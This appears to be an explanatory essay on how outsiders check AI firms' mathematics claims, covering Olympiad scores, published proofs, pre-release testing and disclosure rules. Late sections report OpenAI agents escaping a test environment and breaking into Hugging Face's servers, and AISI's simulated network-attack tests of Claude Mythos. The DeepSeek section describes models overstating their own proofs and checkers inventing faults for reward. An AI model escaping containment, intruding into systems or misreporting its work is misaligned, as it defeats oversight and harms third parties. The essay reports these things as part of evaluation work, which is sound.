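1. Gemini writes a solution and then reworks its own draft.
2. The same model, now under instructions to act as an Olympiad grader, goes through the solution step by step. It gives a one-sentence verdict and lists every fault, quoting the passage where each occurs. It labels a fault either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the step may be right but the proof doesn't establish it.
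3. Gemini receives the list and revises the solution.
4. The revised solution goes back to the grader. The loop ends when a solution passes the check repeatedly, or when revision keeps failing to remove the serious faults.

Best-of-32 selection discards 31 attempts and cannot repair the one it keeps, while the loop can keep the sound parts of a proof and work on the rest. Each round also gives the model more room to reason. With the loop, Gemini solved problems 1 to 5, which would earn 35 points, the same as both companies' models. (Huang and Yang give the accuracy as about 85.7 percent, but five problems out of six is 83.3 percent.) Gemini failed to solve problem 6 here too. It gave an easy upper bound as the answer and used a false claim about where a tile can lie to try to show that nothing smaller would work.

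In the first version of the paper, Huang and Yang told Gemini to use mathematical induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry, which turns shapes into coordinates and equations, on problem 2. In a later version they deleted these hints, changed nothing else in the code and still got complete solutions, though this took more computing. In a further version, they reported that Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved all five problems without hints. Both models also failed on problem 6.

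Huang and Yang printed the proofs in full but graded them themselves, so the jump from 32 to 83 percent combines a change of method with a change of graders. MathArena's team avoided this problem in a later test, running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students that also requires proofs. The model alone scored 57.7 percent, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human contestants. With the loop, it scored 94.5 percent, which would have placed it third. The contest took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, so they could not have tuned the loop to its problems.

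The loop appears to work mainly by turning near misses into complete proofs. In Google's tests, it barely raised Gemini's score on the newly written advanced problems, where the model had few near misses to repair. This fits Epoch's view that the 2025 gold medals realised potential that earlier models already had.

Huang and Yang's result removes one reason to doubt the companies' claims, because it shows that a public language model could write five such proofs in July 2025. It also makes the score weaker evidence of a breakthrough. OpenAI presented its medal as the product of new general-purpose techniques, but Huang and Yang got the same marks from an existing model with a fairly simple program around it. Their work has no bearing on whether OpenAI's model worked without tools, or whether a person chose among its attempts.

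### An open-weight model that checks its own proofs

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a commercial service, which Google can change or withdraw. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone can download and keep. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it to judge proofs as well as write them.

Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 problems from an online archive of contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model to check proofs. If the human score is s and the model's score is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, so a perfect match gives 1 and scoring a fatally flawed proof as perfect gives 0.

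A checker can earn this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if it invents the fault it reports. The team therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. When they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by that same model. The accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

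The proof-writing model had to submit its own assessment with each proof. The proof's score made up 76 percent of the reward, and the assessment's honesty and soundness made up the other 24 percent. A model that wrote a worthless proof therefore earned 0.24 if it accurately described the faults and 0 if it declared the proof perfect. Without such training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate checker could easily find mistakes. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced human scoring with repeated automatic checks.

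For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times. It takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the reports from its checks, and writes a revised proof for every pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. A problem that uses every round requires more than 8,000 proofs and, if each proof gets all 64 checks, over half a million checks.

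The model solved problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 Olympiad and failed problem 6, scoring 83.3 percent. Shao and colleagues write that "mathematical experts" assessed the proofs but do not name them, so this marking has about as much authority as OpenAI's own marking did in July. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published the model and the search procedure, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun the search, change the number of attempts and have somebody else mark the new proofs. They can also test the claim of general ability by giving the model any other set of problems.

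### Had the models already seen the answers?

Solutions to the 2025 problems were online within hours of the exam. A model could have memorised them in training or looked them up, or the people who built the scaffold could have passed information about them to the model. This worry is justified because MathArena's team found strong signs that models had seen the problems of AIME 2024, an American school contest with short answers.

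Huang and Yang's Gemini 2.5 Pro results are the least likely to be contaminated, because Google released the model before the Olympiad. Contamination is harder to rule out for GPT-5, which was released in August, after the Olympiad. Huang and Yang left out Deep Think and similar products partly because users could not turn off web search in those products' apps.

The hints were another possible leak, because somebody who has read a solution to problem 1 knows that induction works. Huang and Yang answered that such general advice only reduces searching, and the later runs without hints support this. Somebody who did not know the solution could try ten standard techniques in turn, which would take about ten times as much computing as trying only the right one. That difference matters when comparing how much computing was used, but much less when judging whether the model could write the proof.

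It is harder to rule out that DeepSeekMath-V2 saw the contest's solutions in training. The model came out four months after the contest, and Shao and colleagues say their training problems favoured contests after 2010 but give no end date. Still, the solution to problem 6 was as public as the others, and the model failed to produce it. The model also beat Google's gold model on the basic half of the proof test that Luong and colleagues built, and came fairly close to it on the advanced half, which includes problems that no contest had used. DeepSeek's own experts marked the proofs for that test, following Google's guidelines.

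### The 2026 Olympiad and FrontierMath

Models may have seen an old exam's problems in training, and testing them on a new exam addresses that objection better than any argument about the old one. Students sat the 2026 Olympiad on 15 and 16 July, and gold required 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Several public models available by then had training data that ended before the exam.

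*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five of them. The testers ran each model in its maker's web interface, its maker's coding agent, and a scaffold called AutoFyn. A proof earned seven points only if it was complete, and zero if it left any essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three former Olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest in both its maker's agent and AutoFyn. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points (bronze) in its maker's agent to 32.0 (gold) in AutoFyn, with the same parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points. None of the 18 runs by less advanced models, in either kind of agent, solved problem 3, so the scaffold did not make up for a weaker model on the hardest material.

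*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that one workflow solved all six problems, both with GPT-5.6 Sol and with the open model Kimi K3. It used versions of the problems that the company Axiom Math had translated into formal language, and it graded each one only as solved or unsolved. On a separate collection of 304 formal problems, the workflow raised the number that GPT-5.6 solved from 112 to 251.

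Nvidia's Nemotron entry comes closest to repeating the 2025 claims with the missing details included. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) explains how the team trained the system, which officially entered the 2026 Olympiad. The contest's graders gave it 30 points, with full marks for four proofs and one point each for its attempts at problems 3 and 6. The system generated about 707 million tokens and used 1,464 hours of processor time to find the six proofs it submitted, finishing each within 100 minutes. Even if it worked on one problem at a time and spent the full 100 minutes on each, it must have used nearly 150 processors at once on average. Neither OpenAI nor Google gave the figures needed to make this calculation for 2025.

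The Nemotron team's internal checker and a separate model-based evaluation agreed closely throughout the run, but both gave credit for proofs of problems 3 and 6 that the official graders gave only one point each. Two automatic graders can make the same mistakes, which matters most on the problems that separate a gold medal from a perfect score. The full marks that the investor Deedy Das reported for four systems in July 2026 therefore call for caution. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) lists the systems as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, along with Kimi K3, but does not say who marked their proofs. The later results for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 make his report easier to accept.

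Public models have far exceeded the FrontierMath scores that were once remarkable for an unreleased model. The Deep Think version of August 2025 had already passed the level that OpenAI claimed for the unreleased o3, though on a changed set of problems and with web search. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), the leading scores were close to the maximum even on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on that tier for the new model (97.6 in the detailed table), compared with 83.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These are the best scores at any effort setting, on a revised edition of the tier. Deep Think had scored 10 percent on the original edition a year earlier.

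According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 30 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, so memorisation could in principle have helped. But a model that recalled those 30 perfectly and failed the rest would score 60 percent on the original set. Memorisation is even less likely to explain Anthropic's score, because most developers other than OpenAI have seen only the handful of public sample problems. OpenAI ran its tests in its research environment or through the service it sells to programmers, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. A small gap may therefore remain between the reported results and what customers get, but customers got access within days and outsiders could measure the gap.

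### Re-proving the matrix multiplication bound

Outsiders can test a public model on an exam by giving it the questions and hiding the answers. They rarely do this with a research theorem, because announcing the result means publishing the proof. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that on 2 October 2026 OpenAI published a new upper bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices and said it had come from an unnamed internal model. Within six weeks, several mathematicians had proved the same bound using their own methods.

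The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices can be repeatedly divided into four blocks, and using his method at every level reduces the number of steps to about n^2.81, where 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. Decades of further work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and OpenAI's proof lowered it to 2.25. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the mathematics OpenAI released that month, describes the proof as 13 pages long and non-constructive, meaning that it proves that fast methods exist without producing one.

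On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) published a version of the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. It extends the bound, which OpenAI had proved for complex numbers, to every field (any number system with the usual four operations). It also proves that no combination of the argument's ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4. On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave a simplified proof that also works over every field in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

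Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, went furthest from the original on 30 October by constructing the algorithm explicitly. He started from a lemma in OpenAI's paper that gets three polynomial products out of one longer multiplication. He generalised it to get c + 2 products out of c multiplications, for any sufficiently large c, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the saving. Pass then converted the result into a rule like Strassen's, with an exponent as close as one likes to

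(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, already slightly below the record before OpenAI's work. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The algorithm is useless in practice because it saves work only on unimaginably large matrices.

These papers settle the first part of OpenAI's claim, that the output is right, about as firmly as mathematics allows. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) also credits Houxi Lü with extending the key step to further number systems. People who can shorten a proof, generalise it and turn it into an explicit method have understood it, and that understanding is worth having in addition to OpenAI's Lean version.

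These new proofs are much weaker evidence about what public models can do. Pass used the released GPT-6 Astra extensively to study OpenAI's paper, explore constructions and work out proof sketches, but he writes that the main ideas were his own. More importantly, he and the others could work from OpenAI's proof. Finding a better proof of a known result is a different task from discovering the result, so re-proving it cannot show whether an internal model made the discovery unaided.

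An outsider could still run a fairer test by giving the launch version of Astra the problem as it stood in September, with web search switched off, and seeing how close it gets to 9/4. OpenAI launched Astra about a month before it published the proof, so that version could not have learned the proof from the public paper. Success would show that a public model could have made the discovery, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on the unpublished work. A failure would mean little to anyone who didn't know how much computing the internal model had used.

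### How long recreation took

The lags below run from the announcement to the publication or release of the recreation.

| Announced result | Recreation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad (July 2025) | Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro, hints on two problems | Days |
| Same | Huang and Yang, no hints | Under 6 months |
| Same | Shao and colleagues, open-weight model | 4 months |
| Same | Google's public Deep Think | 7 months |
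| Over 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | Released Deep Think, 29% on a later set | About 7 months |
| Full marks at the 2026 Olympiad (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5 in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* | 2 months |
| Same | Kimi K3 in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* | 3 months |
| 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication (October 2026) | Amanov and colleagues, re-proof with the original in hand | Under 1 month |
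| Same | Pass, explicit algorithm, with the original in hand | Under 1 month |

These lags are a poor measure of the companies' lead over everyone else. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on sale before the 2025 Olympiad, so the ability that Huang and Yang drew out of it existed before either announcement, and the experiment accounts for the few days' lag. In other cases the lag includes months of training, marking and writing up. Each lag is also counted from the company's announcement, which may come long after its model first reached the level. The table includes only successful attempts. Researchers who fail to match a result with a public model have little reason to publish, so the typical wait for a recreation is probably longer than these cases suggest.

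## Tests by outsiders who were given access to unreleased models

Outsiders can judge an unreleased model more directly by using it than by recreating its results with another system. Companies have given access to unreleased models to chosen mathematicians, evaluation organisations and government institutes. These testers can set tasks the developer has never seen, which makes them the best source on general ability, as long as they count the failures too and can publish them.

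### The mathematicians who got the gold-medal model

When Google released the faster, bronze-level Deep Think in August 2025, it also began sharing what it called the "official version" of the gold model with "a small group of mathematicians and academics". Google wanted to hear how the model could help their research and planned to use their feedback to improve it. AiNews' *Google launches Deep Think in Gemini app for AI Ultra users* reports that the mathematician Michel van Garrel, an early tester, used the model to explore conjectures.

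In October, *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* (Kohli and Rives, 2025) announced a partnership with five institutions: Imperial College London, the Institute for Advanced Study, the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, the Simons Institute at Berkeley and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research. They would receive Google.org funding and access to Deep Think, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for new algorithms. Kohli and Rives describe Deep Think only as "an enhanced reasoning mode", which fits both the subscribers' version and the gold model. The partners were to find problems suited to AI and build tools for them, which they could do well without measuring how often Deep Think is right.

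Most reports from this kind of access record successes. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a typical example, collects case studies from theoretical computer science, economics, physics and optimisation, done with Deep Think and "its advanced variants". In one, the model got past an obstacle in computational geometry by using the Kirszbraun extension theorem, a result from a distant field about extending a map without stretching distances. The collection concludes that these models can now act as "genuine, expert-level collaborators". The cases show that the models sometimes make expert-level contributions, but not how often. If 40 mathematicians each gave a model five research problems and it solved one in twenty, they would have about ten successes, enough for an impressive paper, and about 190 failures.

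Kohli and Rives report that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 20 percent of more than 50 open problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a later, larger study, with its experiments put online for others to explore. AlphaEvolve is a different kind of system from a model that writes proofs, so its success rate is little help in judging such a model.

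Google's later research systems make it harder to separate testers from developers. The team that built the Aletheia agent on an advanced version of Deep Think (Feng and colleagues) includes mathematicians from Berkeley, Brown and Caltech who worked on the project with Google. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench in which a team of AI agents works on a mathematician's project. The workbench scored 48 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time. It runs on commercially available models with no special training, but Google gave it only a limited release, so outsiders lack access to the scaffold, not the models. Early users' reports are qualitative, but the workbench permanently records failed lines of attack in each project's history, and those records would be needed to calculate a success rate.

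Readers still depend on Google's own tests for systematic scores of the gold model. In those tests, Luong and colleagues ran the gold model and the released Deep Think only once each on the 400 short-answer problems, but averaged eight runs for the other models.

The mathematicians with access could have produced an independent score with fairly little effort. They could have written 60 new problems, collected a proof of each from both the gold model and the released version, and marked the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. If the true success rates were 66 and 38 percent, close to the scores Google measured on its advanced proofs, the expected difference would be more than three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

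### Fresh problems, and the question of who runs the model

The First Proof project has a similar design, but it tests public models. Its organisers are mathematicians who collect problems from unpublished research, so that no model can have seen the proofs. They published their first ten problems and gave everyone a week to work on them. According to Harvard FAS, they soon found that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases they could not tell how much a person had helped.

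The organisers ran the systems themselves for the second batch, which they tested and graded between March and June 2026. They turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. Abouzaid, one of the organisers, explained the rule in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*: "If it is not a public model, then we need to run it". Otherwise, he said, it would not be clear what they were testing. The organisers invited both companies and academic teams, but *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers only four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic scaffolds that call public models.

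In the third batch, published in October 2026, the organisers gave five systems one attempt at each of ten problems and a limit of 24 hours. Two or three referees read each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine correct, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three (it abstained on five problems) and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, none. Ten problems is a small sample, but every system faced the same limits, and scores from zero to nine are far more informative than the identical 35s of July 2025.

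Because of Abouzaid's rule, First Proof has no scores for the internal models that outsiders know least about. Evaluation organisations, by contrast, have usually accepted whatever access they could get.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Testing before release is now fairly common for large models, mostly for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's published safety documents, for example, list the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, among the company's outside evaluators (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). One of the fullest public records concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too powerful for general release. Outsiders tested it on hacking and software research, not mathematics, but they had the same access problems.

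#### What the testers reported

AISI used tests it had built itself. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

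AISI gave many of the details missing from the Olympiad announcements. Each attempt at a simulation could use up to 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI did not conclude whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model's parameters at some point in its training), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The change on The Last Ones may well be chance, because two sets of ten attempts by a model with a constant 45 percent success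 rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success at Cooling Tower is somewhat firmer evidence of a better model. The name "Mythos Preview" covered at least two checkpoints within about five weeks, so a score is ambiguous unless the checkpoint is identified.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a limited period in March to test an early version of Claude Mythos. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR was reaching the limits of its method, and more time with the model would not have solved that by itself.

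METR also gave the model an unpublished machine-learning task, according to a third-party summary titled *METR*. The model rediscovered four of the task's five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, build and test the same ideas. The summary also lists the model's weaknesses, including poor judgement about which ideas were good, too little testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions. Although the test was small, it is good evidence about general ability because the model could not have memorised the solution.

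#### What stayed closed

Anthropic published a long system card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Judging by its table of contents, about two pages cover outside testing of the model's autonomy. In a separate risk report, Anthropic removed text that it thought would help people misuse the model or reveal commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's technical staff and an internal review team could read the full version. Some outside reviewers were to get it too, and Anthropic said it would ask all the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

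Some of Anthropic's own measurements are also hard to repeat. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but used internal benchmarks as well as public ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public index.

Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, use the release to illustrate a wider problem. They list a public technical report, a risk assessment, and independent evaluations by AISI and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. But they write that key sections of the risk report are redacted, the capability evaluations rely substantially on Anthropic's internal methods, and third parties cannot reproduce the claims that matter for safety. They chose this example because they consider it the most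 cooperative disclosure they could find.

Their account fairly describes the general reader's position but omits that AISI could repeat its measurements. AISI owned its tests and ran them again when a newer checkpoint appeared, which a university laboratory could not have done. A body with its own private tasks and continuing access can do this even while the model stays closed, and that is much better than one company reporting one result.

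### A proposed disclosure rule for NeurIPS

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a rule for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Papers that claim a powerful model is safe enough, or below some danger threshold, would have to list each such claim and the evidence needed to check it. The strength of the claim would depend on who could see that evidence.

| Disclosure | When it applies | What the paper must provide | What the claim can support |
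|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version, instructions for rerunning the test | Full empirical support |
| Controlled | Public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons for secrecy | Context only |

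Under this rule, a company could still mention that it had monitored a model for 90 days without an incident, but it could not use the records to justify the release unless someone outside the company could inspect them. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. Every claim would also need a scope statement listing the checkpoint tested, the test environment, the surrounding software, and the known uncertainties.

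The conference would begin with a checklist. In the second year it would try out a confidential panel of five to seven people, who would review at most five papers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that dangerous material must stay secret. They reply that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine secret material without publishing it. Critics might also object that a laboratory test cannot predict behaviour in use. They agree, and would include this limitation in the scope statement. To guard against leaks and companies capturing the panel, they would admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, with fixed terms, logged access and a five-year bar on judging former collaborators.

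They are less convincing on the two remaining objections, that companies don't need a conference's approval and that strict rules would drive them away. They answer that laboratories submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate publication does not. But a conference can only set terms for people who want to publish there, and Anthropic published its Mythos documents on its own websites, while the two Olympiad results appeared in a series of posts on X and on a company blog.

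The rule would not have covered the Olympiad results. It applies to statements that a model is safe enough, not to scores that nobody uses to justify such a statement. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare different kinds of claim and rate capability benchmarks as moderately reproducible, because developers often publish the questions. That rating assumes that other people can run the model, but readers cannot run an internal model even if they have the questions. A scope statement would still take a company little effort. For the gold medals, it would have had to identify the checkpoint and describe the software that ran the parallel attempts.

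### Why the terms of access matter

Selected access is useful in mathematics because a company that thinks a model is too expensive or too dangerous to sell can still let outsiders test it on new problems, as OpenAI did when it let ARC Prize try the o3 preview. New problems are especially important because outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

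If METR has too little time to get the best out of a model, the model's score will be too low. This seriously weakens a company's claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, but it matters less for a claim that the model can do something, because the score is then a cautious estimate. A result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore still good evidence of a long time horizon, even if the test was hurried.

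The company's choice of testers can bias the reported results. A mathematician given free early access to a model has reasons to keep a good relationship with the company, and enthusiasts are more likely to accept the offer. Even if everyone is honest, both factors can influence which problems people try and which results they write up. A score on problems chosen in advance is less open to this bias than a collection of testers' experiences. It would also help if testers announced the problems, the number of attempts and the marking rules before they started.

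Payment and confidentiality raise a similar concern, because a tester's contract may determine whether bad results are published. Google paid for Epoch AI's study of the public version of Deep Think, but Epoch was free to report the model's failures. This freedom probably matters more than who pays. If a company can veto publication, readers see only the results it allowed and can't tell how many it withheld.

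Outside testers have the most trouble checking which model they are testing. When they send questions to a company's server, they cannot see which checkpoint is answering, how many attempts it makes or what software chooses among them. The company could lend out a system with more or less computing than it used for the announcement. Any difference may be innocent, since developers keep training their models. Because of these uncertainties, First Proof insisted on running systems itself, though even that would not prove that the model it received had produced an earlier result. Testers given access in August therefore could not confirm how the gold model had worked in July. They could find out what the model Google lent them could do on new problems, which is more useful for most purposes.

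### The dispute over contact with METR

Outside testers also depend on employees who can answer their questions, and a dispute at OpenAI drew attention to this in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

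OpenAI then dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details, and its statement to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR.

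The two accounts could both be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an auditor he is supposed to talk to. Outsiders cannot judge between them without knowing what Korbak shared and which rule OpenAI thinks he broke. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope".

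## Published proofs from models nobody else can run

A company can convince mathematicians that a theorem is true without giving outsiders access to the model that proved it. Mathematicians need only the proof, because they can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones regardless of who or what wrote it. If the proof is in Lean, a computer can check the steps. By contrast, outsiders checking a claim that an internal model is good at diagnosing illness would need the model, or at least a large sample of its diagnoses.

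Checking a published proof establishes only that the theorem is true. Readers can't tell from the finished proof how many attempts failed or whether a colleague gave a useful hint. The same text could be the best of 10,000 drafts or a lucky first draft, and the model that wrote it might fail at every other problem in the field.

### The Olympiad proofs

Readers of the ten proofs that OpenAI and Google posted in July 2025 could judge each model's approach and how well it explained itself, as well as whether the proofs were correct. OpenAI's model, for example, used long algebra in place of a geometric argument. Tao later complained that AI models can spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest part of a proof into a few sentences, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. Such writing slows markers down but seldom prevents them from judging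 a proof of an Olympiad problem, because they already know a fairly short solution. Neither company posted a failed attempt at problem 6, which would have shown more about the limits of the two systems than another correct proof.

The Olympiad proofs are especially weak evidence about the conditions under which they were produced, because people could already solve the problems. One good former contestant could have given a model the solutions. There is no sign that anyone did this, but the proofs would look the same if someone had.

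Help of that kind is harder to give on an open research problem, because no one has a proof to pass on. A correct proof of an old conjecture shows that the company's people and models together did something new, even if readers can't tell which parts came from the models.

### Disproofs of two old conjectures

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, which is only slightly more than n because c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Math Scholar reports that in May 2026 a model developed by OpenAI used advanced number theory to find less symmetric patterns with many more pairs. Smithsonian Magazine describes the model as internal.

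This conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single drawing could refute it. A checker has to follow a general method for placing more and more points, then confirm that the points are all different and that the number of unit distances is at least n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Mathematicians with the right training can do this from the written argument. The argument doesn't show how the model found the method, but they don't need to know that to check it.

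The Jacobian conjecture is a useful comparison because its disproof came from a public model. According to the conjecture, a map given by polynomials is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes, is the same non-zero number everywhere. A single map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place would refute it, and anyone can confirm both properties by direct calculation. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a disproof in July 2026 and credited Claude Fable 5. Several independent mathematicians verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

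Outsiders can be equally sure of both disproofs, but they can test only Fable 5 on further problems. To judge whether OpenAI's model is generally good at such problems, they have to wait for OpenAI to announce more results. OpenAI announced ten on 1 August, in fields from sphere packing to group theory, and released 722 manuscripts in October. Successes across many fields are better evidence of general ability than a single theorem, though readers also need to know how many problems the models attempted.

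### The Navier–Stokes run

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. Without viscosity they become the Euler equations. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

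The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Under A and B, a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force stays smooth forever. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth force. A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern periodic flows. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite.

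One can write down almost any incompressible flow, including one with a singularity, and solve the equation for the force f that would produce it. The difficulty is that this force usually has a singularity too. To prove C, one must design the flow so that the other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel, leaving a smooth force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had come close to this before any AI system did. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined infinitely many smooth layers of flow into one with a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth.

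OpenAI had been training its new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The model worked as a team of agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it produced a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, took another 17 hours to translate the result into Lean and check it.

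OpenAI says its agents produced about 130 billion tokens and exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Nvidia's Nemotron system generated 707 million tokens for the whole 2026 Olympiad, about 180 times fewer. OpenAI executives told reporters on a call that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

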